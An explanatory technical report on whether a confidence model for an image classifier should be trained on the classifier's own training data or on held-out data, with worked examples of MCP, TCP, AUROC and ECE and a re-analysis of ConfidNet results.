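# Should a confidence model be trained on the classifier's training data or on held-out data?

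## What is a confidence model, and what data can it learn from?

A confidence model is a second model that estimates how likely a classifier's answer is to be right. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck" for a photograph. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which give every class a probability and answer with the most probable one. The answer alone does not show whether it is right, so the confidence model gives each answer a score that lets people treat doubtful ones differently. Researchers also call a confidence model a failure predictor, an error predictor or a meta-model.

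The classifier already produces one such score, the probability it gave to the class it chose, called the maximum class probability (MCP). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made MCP the standard baseline. MCP is misleading if read as the chance that the answer is right. The paper's classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, got 4.96% of new images wrong, and the average MCP of those wrong answers was 80%. But wrong answers still tended to have lower MCP than right ones, so MCP is useful for ranking answers even where its value is inaccurate.

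A confidence model is meant to outperform MCP, which is hard to do. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared many confidence scores across several image collections and found MCP the best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found no method that beat it consistently. Because MCP performs this well and needs no extra training, a poor choice of training data may be enough to make a confidence model not worth using.

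### The two models

Suppose an engineer has 50,000 labelled images for training an image classifier, the same number as in CIFAR-10's training set. The engineer trains the classifier and then freezes it, so that its weights no longer change. The engineer then runs it on images whose true class is known and marks each answer right or wrong. A second model learns to predict these marks. The classifier has to be frozen because it would make different mistakes if its weights changed, and the marks would no longer describe it.

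A confidence model can take as input the image itself or what the classifier computed from it. *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (Chen, Navrátil and colleagues, 2019) compared two confidence models of the second kind, which it called meta-models. The "blackbox" meta-model received only the classifier's final class probabilities. The "whitebox" meta-model also used the classifier's inner layers. At each layer, a small linear classifier called a probe predicted the class from that layer's numbers alone, and the meta-model learned to predict from all the probes' outputs whether the classifier's final answer was right.

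The extra information did not improve performance on clean data, where MCP and the best whitebox model both scored 0.91 on AUROC, a ranking measure explained below, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers put wrong labels on 30% of the images used for training, MCP dropped to 0.74 and the best whitebox model scored 0.88.

### What the second model learns to predict

The obvious target is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Chen and colleagues used this. It doesn't distinguish a near miss from a gross blunder, since both get 0.

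Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, proposed a finer one, the true class probability or TCP. This is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, whichever class it actually chose. On a right answer MCP and TCP are the same number. On a wrong answer TCP is lower. Here are four invented images from a classifier with three classes:

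| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | True class | Answer | MCP | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | cat | cat (right) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | dog | cat (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | cat | cat (right) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | dog | cat (wrong) | 0.55 | 0.40 |

MCP gives images 1 and 2 the same score, although one answer is right and the other wrong. TCP separates them. It also comes with two guarantees, which hold for any correctly labelled example and any number of classes K:

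- If TCP is above 1/2, the answer is right. The other classes share less than 1/2 between them, so none of them can have won.
- If TCP is below 1/K, the answer is wrong. Had the true class won, every class would have a probability below 1/K, and K such numbers cannot add up to 1.

A TCP between 1/K and 1/2 doesn't guarantee that an answer is right or that it is wrong. Images 3 and 4 both have a TCP of 0.40, and only one of the answers is right. With ten classes this range runs from 0.1 to 0.5, but Corbière and colleagues observed very little overlap between the TCPs of right and wrong answers. They suggest that this is because modern networks are overconfident and so rarely spread their probability evenly.

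Computing TCP requires the true class, which is unknown for a new image. TCP can therefore only be a training target. The confidence model learns to estimate it using labeled images, then estimates it for unlabeled ones. Images 1 and 2 have identical class probabilities, so a confidence model that received only those probabilities would have to give both the same score. To score them differently, it needs information from the image or from the classifier's inner layers.

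ConfidNet, the confidence model that Corbière and colleagues built, takes its input from those layers. It attaches to the classifier's penultimate layer, passes the features there through five further layers, and ends in a function that squeezes the output into a single number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average squared gap between that number and the TCP:

loss = (1/N) × Σ (ConfidNet's score − TCP)², summed over N labelled examples.

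ConfidNet's training has two phases. The first freezes the classifier and updates only ConfidNet's own layers. The second slightly adjusts ConfidNet's separate copy of the classifier's feature-extracting layers, which leaves the original classifier's predictions unchanged.

ConfidNet did modestly better with TCP, the finer target, than with right/wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, its AUPR-Error (also explained below) was 49.94% with TCP and 47.95% with right/wrong labels. On CamVid, a set of street scenes in which the classifier labels every pixel, the figures were 50.51% and 48.96%. A variant that divides TCP by MCP, so that every right answer gets exactly 1, did worse than plain TCP on CIFAR-10 and better on CamVid. The researchers suggest, as an intuition, that TCP carries more information per example, and that this matters most when the classifier makes few errors to learn from.

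### Where the marks come from

Both targets require labelled images, and the engineer has 50,000 of them. The option that takes the least work is to reuse the classifier's training set. Every image in it already has a label, so producing 50,000 marks requires only computing time. The mistakes among them are in-sample errors, meaning errors on examples the classifier learned from. ConfidNet's main results come from this arrangement, although Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, note that a separate validation set can be used instead, and they tried both.

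The alternative is a held-out set of labelled images that the classifier never learned from. The classifier's errors on these images are out-of-sample errors. Chen and colleagues split CIFAR-10's 50,000 images into 30,000 for the classifier, 10,000 for the meta-model and 10,000 for tuning. Their classifier was right on 90.4% of test images, so the meta-model had roughly 960 errors to learn from.

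Calibration work normally uses held-out data. All the correction methods that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) review in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* require a held-out set. The *Probability calibration* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, recommends calibrating on data independent of the classifier's training set.

Every training image can also get an out-of-sample mark from an out-of-fold prediction, which is the answer given by a copy of the classifier trained without that image. Training enough copies, each without a different portion of the data, yields a prediction for all 50,000 images.

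Almost everyone uses some held-out data to choose between versions of a confidence model, even when the model learns its weights from the classifier's training data. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022) reports training ConfidNet on the training set, but with 10% of the images set aside to pick the version that scored best on them. This report is about which data the confidence model should learn its weights from.

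Wherever the marks come from, neither model should learn from the test set. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 separate images for testing. If the confidence model learned from the marks on those images, it could score well by memorising which ones the classifier gets wrong, and its score would be a poor guide to how it performs on new images. If the classifier learned from the test images, its test errors would become in-sample errors and its measured accuracy would be too high. Choosing the best of twenty versions by their test scores also inflates the result, though more slowly, because the best score will be partly due to luck.

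### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Failure detection requires only that wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. Calibration requires that the scores match how often the answers are right. Guo and colleagues give the example that of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right.

Suppose the confidence model scores ten test images, on which the classifier gives seven right answers and three wrong ones:

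| Image | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | right |
| B | 0.95 | right |
| C | 0.92 | wrong |
| D | 0.90 | right |
| E | 0.85 | right |
| F | 0.78 | right |
| G | 0.72 | right |
| H | 0.66 | wrong |
| I | 0.55 | right |
| J | 0.45 | wrong |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. Two right answers score above wrong answer C, six score above H, and all seven score above J. So 15 of the 21 pairs are in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 0.71.

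AUPR-Error is the area under the precision-recall curve with errors as the thing to find. To compute it, go up the table from the least confident answer and, at each error, note what share of the answers so far were errors. J comes first, which gives 1/1. H comes third and is the second error, which gives 2/3. C comes eighth and is the third error, which gives 3/8. The average of the three is 0.68. (Strictly this is "average precision", the usual way of approximating the area.)

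A random score would get an AUPR-Error of about 0.30 here, because the chance level equals the error rate. This makes AUPR-Error hard to compare between classifiers. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier had an error rate of about 5% and an AUPR-Error of 43%. Their classifier for CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, had an error rate of about 21% and an AUPR-Error of 62%, even though its AUROC was lower, at 87% against 93%. Its AUPR-Error was higher because there were more errors to find. AUPR-Error is therefore best used to compare different confidence scores on the same classifier.

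The expected calibration error, ECE, measures the other property. It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

With groups 0.2 wide, images A to E have an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.12. Images F to H have an average confidence of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.67, a gap of about 0.05. Images I and J have no gap, since both their average confidence and their accuracy are 0.50. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the images (5/10, 3/10 and 2/10) and adding the results gives an ECE of 0.076. Ten answers are far too few for a trustworthy ECE, but the calculation is the same for a larger set.

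Halving every confidence in the table keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC and AUPR-Error don't change, but ECE rises to 0.31. Giving all ten answers a confidence of 0.70 reduces ECE to zero, since 70% of them are right, but makes the score useless for finding errors, with AUROC at 0.5 and AUPR-Error at 0.30, both chance level. Jaeger and colleagues therefore treat ranking and calibration as independent requirements, since a score can meet either one without the other.

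Which one matters depends on how people use the score. The most common use is to set a threshold below which the system abstains. In the table, a threshold of 0.70 sends H, I and J to a person. Those three include two of the three errors, so the error rate falls from 30% overall to about 14% (one in seven) among the remaining answers. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that passes unclear cases to doctors. Corbière and colleagues also mention handing over to a back-up system with other sensors or triggering an alarm. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) cites breast cancer screening as a field that uses such filtering.

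A score that only ranks answers is enough for all of this. Jaeger and colleagues point out that an engineer can pick the threshold on validation data without reading the score as a probability, for instance so that the system rejects only 20% of cases or so that at most 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. Calibration becomes necessary when somebody reads the score as a probability, such as a doctor who sees "80%" on a screen and weighs it against other evidence.

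The engineer with 50,000 labelled images has to decide whether to train the classifier on all of them or hold some back for the confidence model. If the classifier trains on all of them, the confidence model has many predictions to learn from, but few are errors, and those errors may not resemble the ones the classifier will make on new images. Holding some images back provides realistic errors, but there are fewer images to find them in, and the classifier loses training examples that might have made it more accurate.

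## What goes wrong when the confidence model learns from the classifier's own training data?

Suppose the engineer trains the classifier on all 50,000 images and takes the confidence model's marks from the same images. The confidence model later has to judge answers on images that are new to both models. The training images are a poor guide to the new ones in four ways:

- The classifier makes few errors on them, so there is little to learn from.
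- Its overall success rate on them is too high.
- Its features and probabilities look different on images it has fitted, so the confidence model meets unfamiliar inputs later.
- The errors that remain are untypical, and many of them may be mislabelled or ambiguous images.

These do different kinds of damage. An inflated success rate, for example, spoils calibration but by itself leaves the ranking intact.

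### The mismatch stated formally

Let f stand for whatever the confidence model receives about an image, such as the features in the classifier's penultimate layer. A confidence model that learns from right/wrong marks with a squared loss does best by giving each f the share of right answers among the images with that f. On the training set, it therefore learns

P_train(right | f),

the chance of a right answer given f among training images. What people need from it is

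P_new(right | f),

the same chance among new images. With TCP as the target, the confidence model learns the average TCP for each f, and the same problem arises.

The features f and the mark can follow different distributions on training images and new images, even though the images come from the same source. Both depend on the classifier's weights as well as the image, and training adjusted those weights to give right answers on the training images. A held-out image had no influence on the weights, so its features and mark follow the same distribution as those of a new image.

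*What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves that a classifier's calibration error is similar on training data and new data if, roughly, every statistic of its outputs and the labels has nearly the same average on both. The difference between training and held-out data then hardly matters. Accuracy is one such statistic, so a classifier that gets 100% on its training images and 80% on new ones fails the condition.

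### Few errors

On CIFAR-100, the classifier that Corbière and colleagues used for ConfidNet was right on 95.56% of its training images and 65.96% of validation images. At those rates, it makes about 2,000 errors on 45,000 training images and would make about 15,300 on 45,000 new images.

Other classifiers make almost no training errors for a confidence model to learn from. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with four different optimizers (the algorithms that adjust the weights). With three of them, training accuracy rounded to 100.0%, which means at most 22 errors. The same networks misclassified 15% to 25% of test images.

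A confidence model can have many thousands of weights, so with 22 errors to learn from, it can memorise which images the classifier got wrong without learning anything they have in common.

A classifier with a low training error rate can still make many training errors, because training sets are large. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that was right on 97.2% of its 50,000 training images and 91.7% of test images. That is about 1,400 training errors, whereas a held-out set of 10,000 images would have supplied about 830 at the test error rate. When the classifier has overfitted only mildly, the training set can therefore supply more errors than held-out data, and the objection to using it has to be about what those errors are like.

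### A success rate that is too high

The effect of the success rate alone is easiest to see in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Bayes' rule splits them into two parts:

P(right | f) / P(wrong | f) = [P(f | right) / P(f | wrong)] × [P(right) / P(wrong)].

The first part describes how typical f is of right answers compared with wrong ones. The second is the classifier's overall odds of being right. For Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki's ResNet-18, they are about 35 to 1 on training images and 11 to 1 on new ones. If nothing else changed, every confidence learned from the training set would have odds about 3.1 times too high. A confidence of 0.90, which is odds of 9 to 1, should then be about 0.74, which is odds of about 2.9 to 1.

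Dividing all the odds by the same number keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC and AUPR-Error would not change. An engineer who knew the classifier's accuracy on new images could also undo the error with a single division. This would require only enough held-out data to measure that accuracy.

The classifier's own probabilities show the same inflation. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, compared ECE on training and test data throughout training. Their main experiments trained networks to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-5m, a collection of millions of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. One network went through the same 10,000 images 100 times. Early on, its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, although it got more than 20% of test images wrong. As it began to fit its particular training images, its training error and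 training ECE fell close to zero, while its test ECE rose almost to the level of its test error. Test ECE approaches test error when a network gives nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, because its average confidence then exceeds its accuracy by about the error rate.

Carrell and colleagues found that, across six families of network, ECE on the training set was close to zero, often even when training error was high. The gap between test and training ECE was also never larger than the gap between test and training error. They present both patterns as observations that hold in most natural settings, but don't claim that they always hold.

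If MCP is already calibrated on the training images, a second model trained on those images has no overconfidence to learn to correct. Temperature scaling, which corrects a classifier's probabilities with a single number, has the same problem if an engineer fits that number on training data.

The networks of Morosini and colleagues show the same pattern. These are their results with the standard training loss:

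| Optimizer | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training ECE | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 100.0% | 75.2% | 0.000 | 0.081 |
| AdamW | 100.0% | 80.7% | 0.000 | 0.061 |
| Muon | 99.5% | 80.3% | 0.003 | 0.065 |
| SAM | 100.0% | 85.0% | 0.006 | 0.020 |

The gap in ECE is well below the gap in error in every row. With SGD, the ECE gap is 0.081 and the error gap is 0.248. The test figures probably overstate how well the networks perform, because they come from the training step that did best on validation data, and performance got worse after that step.

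*Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) reports experiments with a small network on artificial data. Longer training kept reducing a version of calibration error on the training examples but not on the test examples. Adding training examples reduced both the calibration error on test examples and the gap between the training and test values.

### An example with easy and hard inputs

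Suppose a classifier learns from 10,000 inputs, 9,000 easy and 1,000 hard, and new inputs come in the same proportions. The confidence model's only information about each input is whether it is easy or hard.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors in training | 0 (0%) | 20 (2%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Errors on as many new inputs | 180 (2%) | 300 (30%) | 480 (4.8%) |
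| Confidence learned from training marks | 1.00 | 0.98 | |
| Correct confidence | 0.98 | 0.70 | |

The training marks correctly rank hard inputs below easy ones, and the AUROC on new inputs is 0.78, the same as with the correct confidence values. But the confidence is far too high, with an ECE of 0.046, nearly as large as the error rate. If the engineer sends every answer with a confidence below 0.90 to a person, none are sent. With the correct values, the person would see the 1,000 hard inputs, which contain 300 of the 480 errors.

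Correcting for the overall success rate fixes only part of this problem. The overall odds of success are 499 to 1 on the training data and about 20 to 1 on new inputs, so the correction divides all odds by about 25. The confidence for hard inputs falls from 0.98 to 0.66, close to the correct 0.70. The confidence for easy inputs stays at 1.00 because the classifier made no errors on easy training inputs.

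Even the correct ranking depends on only 20 training errors. A held-out set of just 1,000 inputs in the same proportions would contain about 48 errors. If the hard inputs came in ten kinds, with 100 of each, each kind would have two training errors on average. A given kind would have a 13% chance of having none, which would make it look as safe as the easy inputs.

If the classifier memorises its training set completely, it makes no training errors even on hard inputs. All 10,000 marks are then "right", so the confidence model learns to output 1.00 for easy and hard inputs alike, and its AUROC falls to 0.5, which is chance. Failure predictors for ImageNet, a very large photograph collection, have come close to this, predicting that nearly every answer was correct.

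### When every training answer is right

The same thing happens with any classifier that makes no training errors, whatever the confidence model can see. The class it chose is then the true class for every training image, with three consequences:

- The right/wrong target is 1 for every image. A confidence model that always outputs 1 has a loss of zero.
- TCP equals MCP for every image, as it does for any right answer.
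- TCP divided by MCP is 1 for every image, so that target is constant too.

With TCP as its target, the confidence model therefore learns to reproduce MCP, which the engineer already has. It cannot learn to do better than MCP from these targets.

Two of the three reviewers of the 2019 ConfidNet paper by Corbière and colleagues raised this problem. One pointed out that if the classifier fitted its training data well, the true class probability (TCP) would usually equal the maximum class probability (MCP). The other noted that people often train neural networks to zero training error, and asked whether the researchers had stopped earlier. All three asked about held-out data or proposed using it.

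TCP can still vary when every answer is right, since one image may get 0.6 and another 0.99. In practice this variation shrinks too. Morosini and colleagues show that for a classifier with no training errors, ECE on the training set is simply the average of 1 − TCP. A training ECE of 0.000, as with SGD and AdamW, means an average TCP of at least 0.9995. They also derive a bound for K classes:

average of (1 − TCP) ≤ (K − 1) × average of e^(−m),

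where m is the margin, the lead of the true class over its strongest rival in the classifier's raw scores, before it converts them into probabilities. Margins keep growing as training continues, so TCP moves towards 1 everywhere. With ten classes and a margin of 10 on every image, the average TCP is above 0.9995. The finer information that was the reason for preferring TCP to right/wrong marks has then almost gone.

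### Features and probabilities that look different

ConfidNet takes the features in the classifier's penultimate layer as input. Late in training, the features of all the training images in a class often cluster tightly, and in the limit they converge to a single point. Researchers call this neural collapse. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) tested whether it also occurs with new images.

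They trained three types of network on five image collections, including CIFAR-10, and continued past zero training error until the training loss was also close to zero. They measured collapse by dividing the spread of features within each class by the spread between the class averages, so zero means complete collapse. The training features collapsed in most settings, but a noticeable spread remained in some, such as the VGG network on CIFAR-10. The test features did not collapse in any setting.

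If collapse were complete, a confidence model for CIFAR-10 would be trained on only ten distinct inputs, one for each class. New images would produce features scattered around and between those ten points. The confidence model would not have been trained on such features, so its scores for them would depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

Hui and colleagues also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more images, the test features became more tightly clustered and the training features less so, at least when the researchers stopped training. A larger training set therefore reduces the difference between the two.

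Earlier layers may be less affected. In a preliminary experiment on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first hidden layer least. This suggests that new inputs would differ less from the training inputs for a confidence model that reads all the layers, such as the whitebox model of Chen and colleagues, than for one that reads only the last. The experiment did not include a confidence model, so this is a guess.

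The output probabilities also differ between training images and new images, and privacy research has measured by how much. A membership inference attack attempts to infer from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training set. If a simple threshold on MCP can do this, a confidence model can also distinguish training images from new ones.

Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki measured this on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images for two classifiers. One was the ResNet-18 described above, with a gap of 5.4 points between training and test accuracy. They deliberately overfitted the other by training it on only 5,000 images without the usual random cropping and flipping, and it reached 100% on training images and 54.9% on test images. AUROC here is the probability that a random training image gets a higher MCP than a random test image:

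| | Gap of 5.4 points | Gap of 45.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average MCP | 0.017 | 0.216 |
| AUROC, training against test images | 0.537 | 0.943 |

For the first classifier, the two sets of images have almost indistinguishable MCP values. For the second, the values barely overlap, so a confidence model trained on one set would rarely have seen inputs like those in the other. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) likewise found that the success of membership inference attacks correlates strongly with the gap in accuracy.

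### Errors that are untypical

Most of the errors left in the training set are plausibly strange ones. A network learns the ordinary examples first and fits last those whose labels conflict with everything else it has learned. There is good evidence for part of this.

Müller and Markert (2019), in *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets*, gave 3% of the examples in each of 29 datasets a wrong label and trained a classifier on each dataset. They then ranked the training examples by the probability the classifier gave to their labels, lowest first. Among the top 1% of this ranking, 98% of the examples in CIFAR-10 and 94% in CIFAR-100 had a changed label. But these changes were random, such as labelling a lion as a lorry. When they swapped labels only within groups of similar classes, which is closer to how people make mistakes, the figure for CIFAR-100 fell to 43%.

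*Dataset Cartography* (2020) found something similar with natural mistakes in two language datasets. The researchers flagged training examples as probably mislabelled using the probability that a language model gave to each example's label during training. Two of them then relabelled a random sample without seeing the original labels. In the sample from one dataset, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In the sample from the second dataset, the figures were 76% and 4%. *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2021) reports that some of the 50 training images with the highest loss in the original CIFAR-10 were mislabelled or too ambiguous for people to classify, including confusions between bird and airplane.

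All three studies looked at the most extreme examples, and none counted how many of a finished classifier's training errors are of this kind. That number must also depend on how long the classifier trains. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) examined two networks after only two passes through correctly labelled data. The networks still got about 9% of the examples wrong because they hadn't learned them yet, and a method for finding wrong labels flagged 60% to 65% of those errors even though the labels were correct.

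At the other extreme, a network that trains long enough fits the wrong labels too, so they no longer show up as errors. Müller and Markert used strong measures against overfitting for this reason. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) stops training about halfway. So the claim that training errors are mostly mislabelled or ambiguous fits best between these extremes, when the network has learned the ordinary examples but hasn't memorised the rest, and it is still a conjecture for a typical finished classifier.

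Where the claim does hold, the confidence model learns to distrust some good answers. If a picture of a dog is labeled "cat" and the classifier answers "dog", the answer is right but is marked "wrong". Held-out images have wrong labels too, but the classifier makes more real errors on held-out images, so a smaller share of the "wrong" marks are false. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong in both sets and the classifier gives the true class on all of those images. If its answers disagree with the label on 2% of training images and 10% of held-out images, half of the "wrong" marks are false in the training data, compared with a tenth in the held-out data.

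Memorisation also removes errors selectively. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) estimated how much having an ImageNet or CIFAR-100 image in the training set raises the probability that a network gives that image its label. Images with an increase close to 0 were clearly typical, while those with an increase close to 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. Such an image is almost always marked "right" in-sample but would almost always have been marked "wrong" out-of-sample. Some of these images are just unusual, and those are the ones that could have taught the confidence model what a difficult image looks like.

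### When the gap is small

These problems depend on how closely the classifier has fitted its training images. Carrell and colleagues also trained a network on a million images, using each only once. Its test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 throughout training, even while its test error was high. Its training and test ECE both approached zero, so an image used only once in training was nearly as good as a new one.

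This isn't an unusual way to train. Hui and colleagues point out that networks trained on huge collections of internet data often don't complete a single pass through them. These networks don't show neural collapse on their training data, yet can be as accurate as networks that have fitted theirs completely. Language models that have only been pretrained are often well calibrated, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that this extends to the meaning of their answers.

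The gap can also be small because the task is easy. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that when the classes are cleanly separable, a certain training procedure produces both collapsed training features and a test error that approaches zero as the training set grows. Features of training and new images should then look alike, but held-out data will also contain few errors.

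The engineer can compare the classifier's accuracy on its training images with its accuracy on held-out images. Suppose it is right on 92% of its 50,000 training images and 91% of held-out images. The training set then provides about 4,000 fairly realistic errors, while 10,000 held-out images would provide 900, so the training set is probably the better choice.

But the gap has to be small relative to the error rate. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, note that even models that have not overfitted can reveal a small subset of their training examples. The MCP of the milder of Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki's two classifiers hardly distinguishes training images from new ones. The gap is only 5.4 points, yet the classifier's error rate is three times as high on new images as on training images. A confidence model trained on those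 training images would receive familiar inputs when it was used on new images, but it would still be much too confident.

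## What happened when the two were compared directly?

The clearest direct comparison comes from Corbière and colleagues' work on ConfidNet. When they submitted their 2019 paper to NeurIPS, they had trained ConfidNet on the classifier's own training set. Their preliminary experiments with held-out data had been inconclusive. After the reviewers asked about this, the team ran the comparison on all their datasets and added the results to the published paper.

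The three reviewers of Corbière and colleagues' paper asked about held-out data for different reasons. One thought it would fix the problem that TCP is almost the same as MCP on images the classifier has fitted. Another expected it to give better results, at least when ConfidNet is trained to predict whether the classifier is right or wrong, and to make ConfidNet less sensitive to how the classifier was trained. The third thought it was unclear which data ConfidNet would learn more from.

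### Six classifiers, two versions of ConfidNet

The researchers used six classifiers. Two of them read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. One was a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a very simple network with one hidden layer of 100 units, and the other was a small convolutional network, the usual type for images. A similar small network read house numbers from street photographs in the SVHN collection. A larger network, VGG-16, classified CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and SegNet labelled the pixels of CamVid's street scenes.

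The held-out version of ConfidNet learned from a validation set containing 10% of the examples. Both versions learned to predict TCP, and the researchers compared them by AUPR-Error on test data. The table adds MCP as a baseline:

| AUPR-Error (%) | MCP | ConfidNet, training set | ConfidNet, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 37.70 | 57.34 | 33.41 |
| MNIST, small network | 35.05 | 43.94 | 34.22 |
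| SVHN | 48.18 | 50.72 | 47.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.36 | 49.94 | 48.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.99 | 73.68 | 73.85 |
| CamVid | 48.53 | 50.28 | 50.15 |

The training-set version did better in five of the six settings, by a wide margin on MNIST and by 0.13 points on CamVid. On CIFAR-100 the held-out version was ahead by 0.17 points.

The confidence model trained on the classifier's training data beat MCP in every setting. The one trained on held-out data did worse than MCP on both MNIST classifiers and on SVHN, so in those three settings an engineer would have done better to skip the second model and use the classifier's own probabilities. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CamVid, the held-out version kept most or all of the training-set version's improvement over MCP.

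Both versions of ConfidNet were probably trained for the same classifier. Corbière and colleagues write in their 2020 paper that they set aside 10% of the training images in each collection anyway, to choose the best version of the classifier and of ConfidNet. They could therefore train the second ConfidNet without retraining the classifier. If they did, the experiment compares two sources of marks for one classifier, and doesn't measure how much the classifier loses by training on fewer images, because it was trained without the held-out images in both cases.

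### Which differences are larger than noise?

The 2019 table gives one number per setting and doesn't show how much that number would vary if the researchers repeated the training. One reviewer had already raised this problem about another part of the paper, writing that ConfidNet's gains of up to about 2 points from using TCP instead of right/wrong labels were not statistically significant. Several of the differences between using training data and using held-out data are just as small.

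Corbière and colleagues later averaged the training-set version's results over five runs for the image collections, and Corbière's thesis did the same for CamVid. Both works reprint the held-out version's single scores from 2019.

The spread of the training-set version over those five runs gives a rough yardstick. If the held-out version varies as much and independently, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large:

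| | Lead of the training-set version in 2019 | Standard deviation over five runs | Expected noise in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 23.93 | 1.90 | 2.7 |
| MNIST, small network | 9.72 | 3.75 | 5.3 |
| SVHN | 2.76 | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.17 | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| CamVid | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.4 |

Only the MLP result clearly exceeds the expected noise. The leads on the small MNIST network and on SVHN are a little under twice the expected noise, which is suggestive. The CIFAR-10 lead is weaker evidence, and the differences on CIFAR-100 and CamVid are indistinguishable from zero.

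This standard may be too strict. MCP's scores also varied between runs, and since MCP has no second model, that variation must have come from the classifier. Two versions of ConfidNet applied to the same classifier share this source of variation, so its effect partly cancels in the difference between their scores.

The small MNIST network's AUPR-Error is noisy because it depends on how the confidence model ranks just 90 errors. The network classified 99.10% of the 10,000 test images correctly.

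The five-run results also show that a single run can give a misleading score for MCP. On the MNIST MLP, MCP averaged 47.25 ± 1.67, almost ten points above its 2019 score. The held-out version scored 33.41, which is about 4 points below MCP's 2019 score but almost 14 points below the five-run average, so it is uncertain how far it falls short of MCP.

### Does the number of errors explain the result?

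Corbière and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of errors in the held-out set. Their MNIST classifiers were right on more than 97% of images, both in the training set and outside it, so the small held-out set contained fewer errors than the much larger training set.

The appendix to the 2020 paper by Corbière and colleagues lists each classifier's accuracy, which makes it possible to check this. The table below assumes that the classifier learned from 90% of the training images and that the other 10% were held out. For CamVid it uses the dataset's 367 training and 101 validation images, each with 172,800 pixels:

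| | Error rate, training | Error rate, held-out | Errors, training | Errors, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 1.68% | 2.05% | 907 | 123 |
| MNIST, small network | 1.06% | 0.97% | 572 | 58 |
| SVHN | 4.94% | 3.44% | 3,257 | 252 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.31% | 0.20% | 590 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.45% | 33.04% | 2,003 | 1,652 |
| CamVid (pixels) | 3.31% | 8.28% | 2.1 million | 1.4 million |

The counts are approximate because ConfidNet, like the classifier, trained on randomly altered copies of the images, so the classifier's errors could change from one pass to the next. CamVid's millions of errors also provide much less information than the same number of independent errors would, because neighbouring pixels tend to be misclassified together.

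In the CIFAR-10 row, the classifier's accuracy is 99.80% on held-out images but only 92.19% on test images, although the two should be close. In Corbière's thesis, another VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 scored 93.6% and 93.0%, respectively. The 99.80% may be a misprint, in which case the held-out set probably contained about 390 errors, based on the test error rate. Or the classifier may have been trained on the "held-out" images. The CIFAR-10 result would then compare a large set of training images with a small one and would provide no evidence about held-out data.

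(There is a smaller slip for CIFAR-100. The 2019 paper gives 65.96% as the validation accuracy, but the appendix lists that as the test accuracy and gives 66.96% for validation. This changes the held-out count by only 50.)

The results broadly fit the researchers' explanation. On MNIST and SVHN, the classifier made between 7 and 13 times as many errors on the training set as on the held-out set, and the confidence model trained on held-out data did worse. On CIFAR-100 and CamVid, the two sets contained similar numbers of errors, and the two confidence models performed about equally well.

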